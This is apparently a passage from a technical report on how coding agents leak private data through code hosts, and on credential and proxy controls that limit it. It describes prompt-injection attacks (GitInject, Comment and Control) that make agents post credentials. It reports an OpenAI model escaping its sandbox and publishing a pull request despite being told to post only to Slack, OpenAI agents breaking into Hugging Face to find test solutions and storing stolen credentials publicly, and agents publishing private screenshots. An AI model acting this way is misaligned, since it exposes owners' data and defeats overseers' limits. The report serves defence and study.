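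Once a webhook is set up, the code host sends the data from its own servers, so the data never passes through the sandbox's filter. The messages continue after the sandbox is gone, until somebody removes the webhook. For a push, GitHub's message includes the commit descriptions and the names of changed files, but not the files' contents. A message about an issue or comment includes its text, which can be just as sensitive.

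A proxy around the sandbox can stop this leak only when the agent asks the code host to create the webhook. After that, the evidence is in the code host's settings and logs. After Shai-Hulud, CISA recommended that organisations audit their repository webhooks, although its alert does not describe any theft through a webhook.

### Build jobs have their own network access

Pushing a change can cause code to run on a machine that the agent's filter does not cover. On GitHub, workflow files in the repository define the build jobs and the events that start them. When one of these events occurs, GitHub typically starts a new machine, copies the code onto it and runs the listed commands.

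A build job usually runs the project's tests and build scripts, so an agent can change what runs on the build machine by editing a test, without touching the workflow file. The machine often has unrestricted internet access, and the job may have secrets that the agent never had, such as a token for publishing packages.

Suppose a sandbox permits only pushes to the company's private repository. A malicious instruction leads the agent to edit a test so that the test sends the source code to an outside server. The push goes to the correct repository and contains code that belongs there, so even a proxy that checks the destination would permit it. The source code leaks when the build job runs the test.

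Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, describes build jobs as a potent way out of a sandbox. Haulos develops Airut, a tool for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack, and responded by extending Airut's sandbox to build jobs, so that the network filter applies where the code runs. A company can also keep secrets out of jobs that run unreviewed code, but that does not protect the source code, which the job needs.

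The Nx attackers used build jobs to steal the publishing token. Strumpflohner describes a job that checked pull request titles and let text in a title run as a command. The job had the main repository's permissions, even though a stranger had opened the pull request. The job's own token could also write to the repository, because Nx still used an old GitHub default. In February 2023, GitHub made these tokens read-only by default in new repositories but did not change the setting in existing ones.

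The attackers used that token to create a branch with an altered script and start the publishing job on it. The job passed the npm token to their script. A coding agent that can push branches and start jobs has the same permissions the attackers used here.

Afterwards, Nx stopped using stored npm tokens for publishing. npm now checks the identity of the build job instead, and a person must approve each release. Nx also requires approval before jobs run for any outside contributor, including previous ones.

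The second Shai-Hulud attack also infected many build machines. Wiz estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines, based on about 24,000 files describing the infected systems, roughly half of them duplicates. Most of the rest were on build machines, and GitHub's build service was the most common platform. Filtering an agent's sandbox does not protect build machines that install the same packages without a filter.

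### GitInject's tests of agents in build jobs

Some companies run the agent itself in a build job, for example to review pull requests from strangers. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested in *GitInject* whether outsiders could take control of such agents. The paper dates from June, and a later revision includes data from September.

For each test, GitInject creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, and submits a pull request or issue containing malicious instructions. It then checks what happened on GitHub and deletes the repository. The researchers used a language model to judge whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and checked its verdicts themselves.

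Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one model, including five of the ten attempts to steal credentials. Every workflow except the Claude one for sorting issues was vulnerable to at least one attack.

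In the successful thefts, the agent posted a credential in a public comment. The sandbox blocked direct uploads to outside servers, but the agent could still comment because reviewing pull requests requires that permission. One Cline attack used the same route to reveal the names of the owner's private repositories.

Six of the nine models tested resisted every attempt to steal data or manipulate a review through malicious instructions in a pull request description or an issue. But seven followed malicious instructions in a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which tells an agent how to work on a project. An outsider could add such a file to a pull request, and the agent would load it as guidance from the project's owners before starting the review.

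Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while the most capable Gemini model tested did not. The researchers concluded that operators cannot count on the next model to fix the problem.

Two of the configuration-file attacks also worked against Claude in all five runs on each of two other platforms, GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows that the researchers wrote. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a flaw specific to GitHub, but these runs provide little evidence about other agents on those platforms.

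The researchers measured several defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests. Four of the attacks were attempts to steal credentials, four were attempts to make the agent miss a security flaw, and one ran up the owner's model bill. Only the credential attacks involve a data leak, so the table has a separate count for them.

| Defence | Credential thefts that still worked, out of 4 | All attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Normal review tasks completed, out of 5 |
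|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Do not leave the GitHub token in the copied repository | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including agent instructions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Combine the three defences above | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Combine all four defences | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Restricting commands alone stopped all four credential thefts, but it also prevented one review task that needed the command line. Keeping the token out of the copied repository stopped three thefts without affecting the tested tasks, but it did not protect the Gemini API key, which the agent's own program held. Trusting only certain authors stopped every attack because all the attacks came from outsiders, so that result does not show that the agent became harder to manipulate.

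The tests are limited evidence about ordinary installations. The researchers changed the Gemini workflow's trigger so that pull requests from strangers could run with the repository's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning, but its example uses a safer trigger. GitHub's job tokens also normally expire when the job ends, so a thief has little time to use one, whereas a stolen API key works until someone revokes it.

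The researchers ran each attack only five times per model, so an attack that failed every time could still succeed up to 43% of the time (95% confidence interval). They told the affected companies about the flaws before publication, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

Testing on real build machines mattered because simulators missed most of the successful attacks. The researchers compared three existing simulators with GitInject on 69 test cases, 14 of which succeeded on real machines. The best simulator found four of the 14, and the other two found none. The simulators did not reproduce details such as the token that GitHub's checkout step leaves on the machine.

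In live tests, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs when the researchers submitted a malicious test from the repository owner's account. The same attempt from an outsider's copy of the repository failed because GitHub never started the job. The researchers dropped the attack because it required push access, but many coding agents have that access.

### GitHub's approval rule for its own agent

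GitHub treats its Copilot agent like an outside contributor. By default, when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, build jobs do not run until a person selects "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *About automations* describes the same default for Copilot tasks that start automatically.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting in March 2026 that lets administrators turn off the approval requirement. The setting was for teams that wanted faster test results. Approval was still the default in the August 2026 documentation. GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

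Approval protects the data only if the reviewer reads the changes first. GitHub advises particular care with workflow files, but an altered test or build script can leak data too. Isbarov and colleagues point out that approving a job does not limit what an agent inside it can do.

The rule also depends on GitHub recognising the agent. If another coding agent pushes with a developer's token, GitHub treats the push as the developer's and can start the build jobs immediately. A team using such an agent has to add its own approval step or give the agent a separate account.

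### Where each channel can be controlled

For the last four channels in this table, the data leaves from another machine, so a filter around the coding agent's sandbox can inspect at most the request or push that starts the process.

| Channel | Why companies permit it | Where the data leaves from | Control that can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package lookup or download | The project needs its dependencies | Sandbox, or the mirror if it forwards requests | A decrypting proxy or the mirror's log |
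| Install script or other package code | Some packages need to compile, and tests load their code | Sandbox | The package manager before a script runs, then the network filter when it connects |
| Package upload | npm uses the same host for uploads and downloads | Sandbox | A proxy that reads HTTP methods |
| Message to a chat webhook | Teams want notifications | Sandbox | A host filter for the service, or a decrypting proxy for the exact address |
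| Repository webhook | Companies connect the code host to other tools | Code host's servers | A proxy when the agent creates it, then the code host's settings and logs |
| Change from private to public | Owners need to manage their repositories | Code host's servers | A proxy when the agent requests it, then the code host's logs |
| Code in a build job | The team needs to test its changes | Build machine | Review before the job starts, or a network filter on the build machine |
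| Comment by an agent in a build job | The agent's task is to review code | Build machine, through the code host | Limits on the agent's commands, a check before it posts, or the code host's logs |

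## Data that agents have published through code hosts

Coding agents put private data on code hosts in three incidents and one demonstration, all from 2026. The largest is PixelLeak, a leak of internal screenshots that Glow reported on 29 September 2026.

### Screenshots for reviewers

Each case Glow investigated started when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change, such as a fix to a screen's layout, had worked. The reviewers needed pictures from before and after the change.

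A person can add a picture to a pull request on GitHub's website by dragging it into the page. Agents usually work from the command line, where GitHub's gh program could add text to a pull request but not pictures. The agents therefore created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests. Reviewers saw the pictures in the pull requests, so they had little reason to ask where the files were stored.

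The agents may have first tried a private repository in the developer's own account, and made a public one only after the upload failed or the reviewers could not open the pictures, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). Mynavi News took its account from The Hacker News.

Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The test project was a version of Minesweeper in a private repository. The user asked the agent to change the header's colour and wanted to check the result. The agent created a new public repository and put two screenshots in it.

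According to its recorded reasoning, the agent had to show reviewers the images and keep everything except the game's web page out of the private repository. It wrote that GitHub could not show images from a private repository in a pull request description, because GitHub fetches them without logging in. The agent concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere.

That conclusion was wrong, because Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on for gh, stores images in the private repository, outside its normal branches, where only logged-in users with read access can see them. The agent could also have left the screenshots on the developer's machine and asked the developer to add them in the browser.

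The test shows that a recent model can make this choice without any malicious text, but not how often, because Glow describes only one session. The requirement to keep other files out of the repository probably made the choice more likely, since it prevented the agent from committing the screenshots to the branch under review, where reviewers could have opened them. Glow nevertheless considers the agent's reasoning typical of agents at many of the affected organisations.

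GitHub fixed this problem on 1 September 2026, four weeks before Glow's report. Version 2.99.0 of gh can attach images and videos to issues, pull requests and comments, according to GitHub (2026). Uploading an image requires write access to the repository. The option does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, so agents there still have the problem.

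Agents may also keep using the old method because updating gh does not remove instructions they have saved. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, an instruction file that agents load for later tasks, and applied it to every development ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

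### How much the agents published

Glow counted more than 13,000 images in over 900 repositories, published by developers at over 300 organisations. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow did not name the organisations but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company.

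Some of the pictures showed other companies' data. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published a utility company's billing records while checking a fix to an internal billing screen. Pictures from a financial services firm showed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two recordings from the same firm showed the steps for moving money.

Developers at around a third of the affected organisations ran gitshot, a small open-source program that uploads screenshots for code reviews. The program uploads to a public repository by default, and its documentation warns users about this (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). A developer who reads the warning can choose another tool, but an agent that finds gitshot while working on a task may not tell the developer about the warning.

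Glow's total is less well supported than its finding that agents published images. According to Heaton, Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, so outsiders cannot check how it decided that an agent, and not the developer, had uploaded a particular picture. This matters most for gitshot, because a person can run it too. Glow says that agents found and used it at "several large organizations", so it is unclear who used it at the others. The saved skill is good evidence that agents published the images at one vendor, but it cannot support a count across 300 organisations.

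The Hacker News independently checked part of the account. Heaton reports that the publication found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot, and confirmed from the program's code that gitshot publishes under the user's personal account by default. These findings are consistent with Glow's figure of over 100 public accounts leaking work through gitshot, but they do not confirm the figure of 13,000 images or establish that agents uploaded them.

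Glow sells software that controls what AI agents can do, so it benefits if companies worry about such leaks. Its total could still be too low, because Glow expects it missed some organisations. But if developers uploaded some of the pictures themselves, agents published fewer than the headline suggests.

### Why the companies missed the screenshots

Glow found the images from outside and began contacting the organisations on 9 September. The manufacturer's security team had not noticed the billing records, which were still online when Glow got in touch. The agent had run on an employee's laptop and published the images outside the company's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its repositories.

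In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A company that searches only its own organisation's repositories would miss these. Glow does not define a "case", so the percentage could refer to organisations, repositories or something else.

Personal accounts also make the images harder to remove. Employees normally keep their accounts after leaving the company, so the company may have to ask them to delete its data. Glow therefore recommends checking the accounts of people who have left.

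Even a search of the right accounts can miss the pictures. Some agents attached them to releases, the packaged versions that a repository offers for download, and these attachments do not appear in the repository's list of files. Many scanners also look for passwords in text and do not read pictures. A scanner that could read them would still need a different rule to flag a customer's billing record as private, because the record contains no password.

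Glow has not said whether anyone outside the companies downloaded the images, according to Mynavi News. Deleting the images now would not rule this out, because a visitor could have copied them while they were public.

A host allowlist probably could not have distinguished the uploads from normal work, because both went to GitHub. This is an inference, since the published accounts don't describe any network filter at the affected organisations. A rule that allowed writes only to the company's own repositories could have blocked the uploads to employees' personal accounts, but it might not have stopped the remaining 7% of cases.

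### OpenAI's unrequested pull request

The agents in PixelLeak apparently had no instruction to keep the screenshots off public repositories. An OpenAI model published its work despite an explicit limit on where to post it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model achieved a significant improvement by finding a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the language model.

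OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and opened pull request 287 on the contest's public repository. It first got past a sandbox restriction meant to block outside access, so it did not push through an allowlisted host.

Earlier models had given up on the pull request because they could not get out of the sandbox. This suggests that the network restriction, rather than the instruction about Slack, had kept their results private. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to do better. OpenAI does not say whether the model had forgotten the Slack instruction in this case.

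The leak was one pull request containing one training method. OpenAI says that it was monitoring the model's use and closed the pull request quickly, but does not say who or what noticed it. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring access.

Closing the pull request did not undo the publication. On GitHub, a closed pull request normally stays readable, along with its discussion and code. Several contestants had already seen this one and used the method in their own entries. OpenAI lists six successive record submissions that cite the pull request. The number of training steps fell from 3,030 to 2,890 across them.

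One of those submissions came from another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus read the pull request, used the method and credited it in its final result. Removing the original page would not have removed the method from any of these entries.

The harm was probably small, since participants in the contest share their methods anyway. The same actions would be more serious if they exposed a customer's records. An owner can replace a leaked password, but cannot make a published record or method secret again.

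In this case, a host filter could have blocked the leak without interfering with the assignment, because the model did not need to post anything on GitHub. The sandbox was meant to block the connection but failed. If OpenAI had allowed access to GitHub, perhaps so the model could download the contest's code, a host filter would probably have let the pull request through. This is an inference, since OpenAI describes no such setup.

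### Stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories

In another case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets in git repositories, in July 2026. The agents had been told to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a security evaluation, and they were apparently looking for the test's solutions.

During the intrusion, the agents used public Hugging Face repositories as storage, committing their own tools and the files they had taken. A threat-intelligence team found two of these repositories and described their contents in a post on SC Media.

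The team's software listed 544 objects in the two repositories and retrieved 510. The objects included programs the agents had written and the output of commands they had run, as well as stolen files. One recovered file held 55 sets of configuration data from Hugging Face's servers. Five other files came from an earlier evaluation of an AI agent and included the agent's private strategy notes and a full record of its session.

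The repositories also contained working credentials. One was a temporary key for Amazon's cloud, which an agent published two to three hours after Amazon issued it. The key stayed valid for roughly another three to four hours. A database credential had no expiry date, so it would keep working until somebody replaced it.

The counts of 544 and 510 come from the team's own automated listing. A better-known figure from Hugging Face's investigation, about 17,600, cannot confirm them because it counts actions during the intrusion, as PentesterLab (2026) also reports. The uploads in the two repositories cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so they do not show the total amount of data that the agents took or published.

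Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion. The threat-intelligence team separately found the repositories and could read them without logging in. SC Media reported that the repositories were public throughout the campaign, so anyone who found them in time could have copied the credentials.

As a routine safety check, Hugging Face had also sent the repositories' files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Deleting the repositories would not remove these copies, and researchers with a VirusTotal subscription could still obtain the stolen data there after the incident.

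The evaluation's sandbox only let agents install packages through a mirror, so its filter blocked uploads to Hugging Face. After escaping, the agents worked from an outside machine that the filter did not cover. A shorter allowlist at Hugging Face's end of the connection would not have restored the block on uploads.

A company that puts Hugging Face on its allowlist so that its agents can download models would probably also let through the same kind of upload. This is an inference, as nobody has reported that the July agents used such a connection.

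### Comment and Control

In the Comment and Control attack, outsiders use text on GitHub to make an agent publish credentials there. Security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed it on 15 April 2026, after working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

The researchers tested agents that run in build jobs, as the GitInject researchers did later. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of the disclosure, traces the attack to pull requests and issues written by outside contributors. The agents followed this text and included credentials from the build job in an ordinary write to GitHub. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* gives the exit for each product:

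| Agent | Write that carried the data out | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request comment | Anthropic API key and GitHub token |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue comment | Gemini API key |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Git commit | GitHub token, Copilot tokens and others |

When an agent posts a credential in a comment on a public repository, anyone can read it immediately. Editing the comment later may hide the credential from most readers, but the owner still has to replace it. If the agent commits a credential, it also remains in the repository's history.

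The researchers report three affected products, but not a number of victims. They say many other agents in GitHub's build service work the same way, but a shared design does not prove that the attack works against all of them. It also does not show how many projects had installed the affected agents with valuable credentials.

Guan and his colleagues found the problem through a deliberate search. VPNCentral, citing the news site VentureBeat, reports that CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had no entry for this exact failure. A company that relied on CVE alerts to decide what to fix might therefore have received no warning.

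A host allowlist could not have separated Copilot's leak from its normal work, because GitHub's firewall for Copilot always permits the GitHub hosts that the agent uses. The same conclusion is an inference for the Claude and Gemini agents, because the accounts of the demonstration do not describe a network filter for them. An agent that posts reviews or answers issues has to reach GitHub, and the credentials were sent in the same kind of message. The GitInject results support this inference, since stolen credentials were also sent out in comments there.

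### How the causes differ

A clear rule against publishing might have prevented some of the PixelLeak uploads. Heaton argues that the agents broke no rule they had been given, since they had permission to create repositories and used it to show reviewers the result. But a clear rule may not be enough by itself. In the OpenAI case, the model had a clear instruction about where its results could go and still published them.

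The OpenAI case is also hard to classify as a prompt injection. The model followed text it had read instead of its user's instruction, which fits the usual definition. But the contest's organisers wrote that text for ordinary participants and had no reason to expect it to expose private data. A request to submit results also contains nothing obviously malicious for a scanner to flag.

Comment and Control is a clearer case of prompt injection, because outsiders wrote the text in order to steal credentials.

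In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents looking for a test's solutions took much more than they needed, including credentials and server configuration. No outsider told them to publish this material. They put it in public repositories because they needed somewhere to keep it, whereas the PixelLeak agents published theirs so that reviewers could see it.

In PixelLeak, the code host's log would show an employee's account creating a repository and uploading pictures, which the employee might have done personally. In Comment and Control, it would show the repository's own agent posting a comment or commit, as it does every day. The account and the type of write both look normal, so an investigator would have to look at the content and the destination.

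### Why the cases give no leak rate

These cases show that agents have published private data, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of leaks and the total number of writes by similar agents over the same period, and nobody has published that total.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. This total is not a suitable denominator for PixelLeak, because an agent can push several times for one pull request or create a repository without opening a pull request there. Outside researchers also cannot count work in private repositories, where the PixelLeak tasks began.

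Figures for the whole of GitHub are even less useful, because they do not separate agents from people. Willison reports that the site reached 7.38 billion commits and 30.3 million new repositories a month in 2026, and attributes the growth to agents. Dividing Glow's 900 repositories by 30.3 million would give a tiny percentage with no clear meaning, because most new repositories have nothing to do with screenshots for a private code review.

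Some leaks would be harder to find than the known ones. Glow could count images and the threat-intelligence team could list the two Hugging Face repositories because the images and repositories were public. If an agent sent data to a stranger's private repository, neither search would find it. Companies may also discover leaks and delete them without telling anyone.

Published investigations may also leave out details when the terms that make them possible allow redactions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information from METR's post (METR, 2026). METR could still state whether it believed that OpenAI had removed important information without an agreed description.

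Developers who work without agents can also put private screenshots in public repositories. Glow reports no figure for these developers, so PixelLeak cannot show whether agents publish private images more often than people do.

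## Limiting each write with credentials and a repository-aware proxy

An operator can reduce what an agent can publish by giving it a token with fewer permissions and by placing a proxy in front of the code host to block writes to the wrong repository. The code host's own settings can block some of the remaining writes, including those by agents that run on laptops without a sandbox.

### What each GitHub credential allows

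GitHub accepts several kinds of credential for a push, and some of them allow far more than that.

A personal access token acts for the person who created it. The older type, the classic token, reaches every repository in that person's account and in the organisations they can access, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. It is the only personal token that can write to strangers' public repositories. GitHub also automatically gives it write access to a company's internal repositories, which every member of the company can read.

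The newer fine-grained token covers the repositories of a single user or organisation. Its creator can limit it to particular repositories and choose each permission. It can read any public repository but cannot contribute to one where the user is not a member. GitHub says it plans to remove this restriction, so the safeguard may not be permanent.

A GitHub App is a separate identity that an organisation installs on its repositories. Its installation token lasts an hour and can be limited to a single repository and narrow permissions, according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*. An app can also obtain a token that acts for a user. Mistral AI's coding agent uses one to push code and open pull requests. Such a token can do only what both the user's and the app's permissions allow, according to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*.

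A deploy key is an SSH key for one repository. It is read-only unless somebody gives it write access.

The table assumes that the operator has limited the fine-grained token and the app token to one repository.

| Credential | Can it create a repository? | Can it push to other repositories? | Can it post on strangers' public repositories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token with the `repo` scope | Yes | Yes, wherever the user can | Yes |
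| Fine-grained personal token | Only with the administration permission | No | No, under GitHub's current limits |
| App installation token | Only with the administration permission | No | Yes, it can open issues, according to Haulos |
| Deploy key with write access | No | No | No |

A deploy key works only over SSH, so a proxy cannot read what the agent pushes with it, even though the key looks safest in the table. A deploy key with write access can also do whatever an organisation member with admin access can do on GitHub, so a branch rule that exempts administrators might not stop it. The agent would still need another credential to open a pull request.

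For an agent that works on one repository, an app installation token or a fine-grained token is usually the better choice. The operator should leave out the permissions for administration and for gists, which are text snippets that anyone with the link can read. GitHub's ready-made template for a token that updates code and opens pull requests includes permission to edit workflow files, though GitHub advises users to remove it if they don't need it. Many agents don't need it, and it would let them rewrite build jobs that run outside their sandbox.

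Setup guides for agent sandboxes often call for much more access. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for OpenShell, calls for a classic token with the `repo` scope, as does *yolo-cage* (borenstein, 2026), which describes an open-source sandbox. Both tools restrict the agent with a proxy, but if the proxy has a gap, a classic token lets the agent write wherever the developer can.

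### Tokens from outside the company

Narrow permissions on a company's own token don't restrict uploads made with other tokens. The second Shai-Hulud attack and Pearl's test against OpenShell both used tokens from outside the victim's company. GitHub normally accepts a valid token from any machine, so it treats such an upload as an ordinary write by the token's owner.

Removing the company's token from the sandbox would not prevent this either, because malicious code could still read the files there.

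A control that prevents such an upload has to examine the request itself. It can check which repository the request names, or whether the company issued the credential.

### How a repository-aware proxy decides

A repository-aware proxy runs outside the sandbox and handles all the sandbox's traffic to the code host. It decrypts web requests, and the operator blocks SSH so that every push has to go through the proxy. Each session gets a temporary credential that only the proxy accepts, and the proxy keeps the real token.

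For each request, the proxy can follow these steps:

1. Verify the session credential. The proxy finds out which session the credential belongs to and which repositories and branches that session may use. It refuses the request if the credential is missing, unknown or out of date.
2. Identify the repository and the operation. The URL path names the repository, and the git service name shows whether the client wants to fetch or push. The proxy refuses a repository that is not on the session's list, or a push to one that the session may only read.
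3. Read the reference updates. In a push, these come before the packfile. A single push can change several branches, so the proxy has to read the whole list.
4. Check the branch and the type of update. The reference name distinguishes a branch from a tag, and a row of zeros shows that the push creates or deletes something. If one update breaks a rule, the proxy refuses the whole push.
5. Reject foreign credentials. A request can carry another login in a second header or in the address. The proxy refuses the request so that the code host never receives that login.
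6. Attach the real token in place of the session credential.
7. Forward the request to the code host.
8. Record the session, repository, branch, commit identifiers and decision. The proxy also does this for requests it refuses.

Suppose an agent may create branches in the private repository `company/app` if their names begin with `agent/`. It fixes a login bug and pushes the fix to a new branch, `agent/login-fix`. Git first sends a GET request containing the session credential, the repository's path and the name of the push service. The proxy accepts all three, attaches the real token and returns GitHub's list of references. Git then sends a POST request whose body contains one reference update. The old identifier is all zeros, which means the push creates a new branch. The branch's name fits the rule, so the proxy forwards the request with the packfile.

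Suppose an install script in the same sandbox tries to push the same files to `stranger/notes`, a public repository, with the stranger's token. The opening GET request has no valid session credential, so the proxy refuses it. If the script instead uses the session credential it finds in the sandbox, the proxy accepts the credential but refuses the repository. In both cases, the proxy refuses the push before git sends any file contents. If a program skipped the opening request, its data would reach the proxy but go no further.

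A stranger also could not use the temporary credential to log in to GitHub if an agent posted it publicly, as agents did with real credentials in the Comment and Control demonstration.

The proxy cannot easily recognise a forced update, which discards commits already on the branch. The old and new identifiers in a forced update look like those in an ordinary one, and telling the two kinds of update apart requires the repository's history. The code host has that history, so its branch rules are a better place for this check.

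Content can be unsafe to send even when the destination is correct. If the agent works on a public repository, anyone can read every push the proxy permits, and a push to a private repository can still leak code through a build job.

### Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code

Anthropic uses a proxy of this kind for Claude Code's cloud sessions. In the original design, which Anthropic published in October 2025, git logged in to the proxy with a credential made for the session. The proxy verified that credential, checked that the push went only to the configured branch, attached the real token and sent the request to GitHub.

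In July 2026, Anthropic's proxy still limited pushes to the session's current branch. It now doesn't limit which branches a push can update, though it rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a tag, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*. Anthropic gives no reason for the change and refers customers to GitHub's branch rules. A company that relied on the proxy to protect its main branch now has to set up that protection on GitHub.

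This change has little effect on most data leaks, because a push to the wrong branch of a private repository stays private. It matters more if the company automatically publishes a branch's contents, as some do with their websites.

The limit on repositories matters more for leaks. The proxy refuses GitHub API requests for any repository the user has not attached to the session, so an agent cannot use the API to comment on a stranger's project. The original design also checked the destination of each push. The current documentation describes the limit only for API requests and source archive downloads, so a careful customer would test whether the proxy blocks a push to an unattached repository.

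The proxy doesn't limit which repositories a user can attach. A session can use any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the company installed Claude's GitHub App on only a few, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic tells companies to restrict the accounts' access on GitHub instead. A user can also attach several repositories to one session, so the agent could copy code from an attached private repository to an attached public one without breaking the documented limits.

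Users lose part of the protection if they supply their own GitHub token as an environment variable, because Anthropic passes the token unchanged into the sandbox, where any program can read it. If they leave the variable empty, programs can read only a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real credential after the request leaves the sandbox.

The proxy covers only GitHub, but the default allowlist also includes gitlab.com and bitbucket.org. Anthropic doesn't describe any repository rules for those hosts, so a malicious program with its own GitLab token could probably upload data there. Cloud sessions can't push finished work back to GitLab or Bitbucket, so many customers would lose little by blocking both. They would have to replace the default list with the domains they need.

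### OpenShell's rules for individual requests

The policy in Pearl's test limited only which programs could reach GitHub. OpenShell can also apply rules to individual requests, and its default policy only allows reading from GitHub.

NVIDIA's tutorial shows how this works. A user asks Claude Code to write a short script and push it. The proxy refuses the upload before it reaches GitHub, and the user then adds rules for one repository. Three of them control git:

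- A GET rule lets git read the list of references.
- A POST rule for `git-upload-pack` lets git clone and fetch.
- A POST rule for `git-receive-pack` lets git push.

Without the last rule, the agent could clone the repository but not push to it. A rule based only on HTTP methods cannot allow cloning while blocking pushes.

OpenShell's rules for web requests match the method, path and query text, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. They don't cover the reference updates in a git push, so an agent allowed to push to a repository can change or delete any branch that GitHub lets its token change.

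The tutorial's rule for the GitHub API permits every HTTP method on any path below the repository's own, including the paths for webhook settings and collaborator invitations. An agent with an administrator's token could therefore send repository events to an outside address or invite a stranger into a private repository.

An operator can block these operations with a deny rule, which overrides a broader permission. One of NVIDIA's examples blocks pull request reviews and changes to branch protection. borenstein's yolo-cage blocks webhook changes, merges and repository deletions. It also lets each agent push only to one assigned branch, which is the check that Anthropic removed.

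Several OpenShell defaults can leave a rule without effect. If the operator doesn't specify a protocol for a host, the proxy checks only the host, port and program, and then allows any web request, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The tutorial's full policy has such an entry, which lets Python and its package installers reach github.com and api.github.com, apparently to download packages. A malicious Python package could use that entry to upload data to a stranger's repository, even though the policy limits git to one repository. The operator can prevent this by making the entry read-only.

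OpenShell also defaults to an audit mode, in which the proxy logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends testing a policy in this mode before switching to enforcement. The tutorial turns on enforcement for its GitHub rules, but an npm example in the schema reference sets access to read-only without turning on enforcement. Under the documented default, the proxy would log an upload to npm and let it through.

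For a refused request, the tutorial's log contains these fields:

- the HTTP method and path
- the decision and the reason for it
- the destination host and port
- the protocol
- the name of the policy that applied

The current log puts this information on one line and adds a severity level, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*. It also records which program opened each new connection. One sample entry shows a refused request to create a GitHub repository.

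With request inspection turned on, this log would distinguish the three pushes to github.com that look alike in Docker's and Codex's logs, because the path contains the repository's name. The listed fields don't include the branch or GitHub account, so an investigator would still need GitHub's records for those.

### Why path rules fail for GraphQL

GitHub's REST API gives each repository its own path, so a proxy can allow one repository and refuse the rest. Every request to GitHub's GraphQL API goes to the same address, with the operation and its target in the body, so a path rule can only allow all GraphQL operations or block them all.

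Haulos found this problem in Airut, whose proxy limited the REST API to permitted repositories but let through every GraphQL request. Haulos had Claude attack the sandbox each night as a security test. After several rounds, Claude used GraphQL to open an issue in a public repository to which the REST rules blocked access. A malicious instruction could have led an agent to put private data in such an issue.

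Claude thought the token had been able to open the new issue because the organisation had installed its GitHub App on all its repositories. Haulos found that the token covered only two repositories, neither of them the one with the new issue. According to Haulos, GitHub lets any logged-in account, including an app, open issues in any public repository.

Claude opened the issue in a repository owned by the same organisation as the permitted ones, so the test doesn't show that an app token can post on a stranger's project. Haulos also extends the claim to any valid token, but according to GitHub's documentation, fine-grained personal tokens cannot contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member.

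Airut 0.24.0 added two checks. One reads the identifiers in a GraphQL request and rejects any that refer to a repository outside the permitted set. It works with GitHub App credentials, because the app's installation determines which repositories are permitted. The other is an allowlist of GraphQL operations, which lets an operator stop an agent from opening issues anywhere, even in repositories where the agent may push code.

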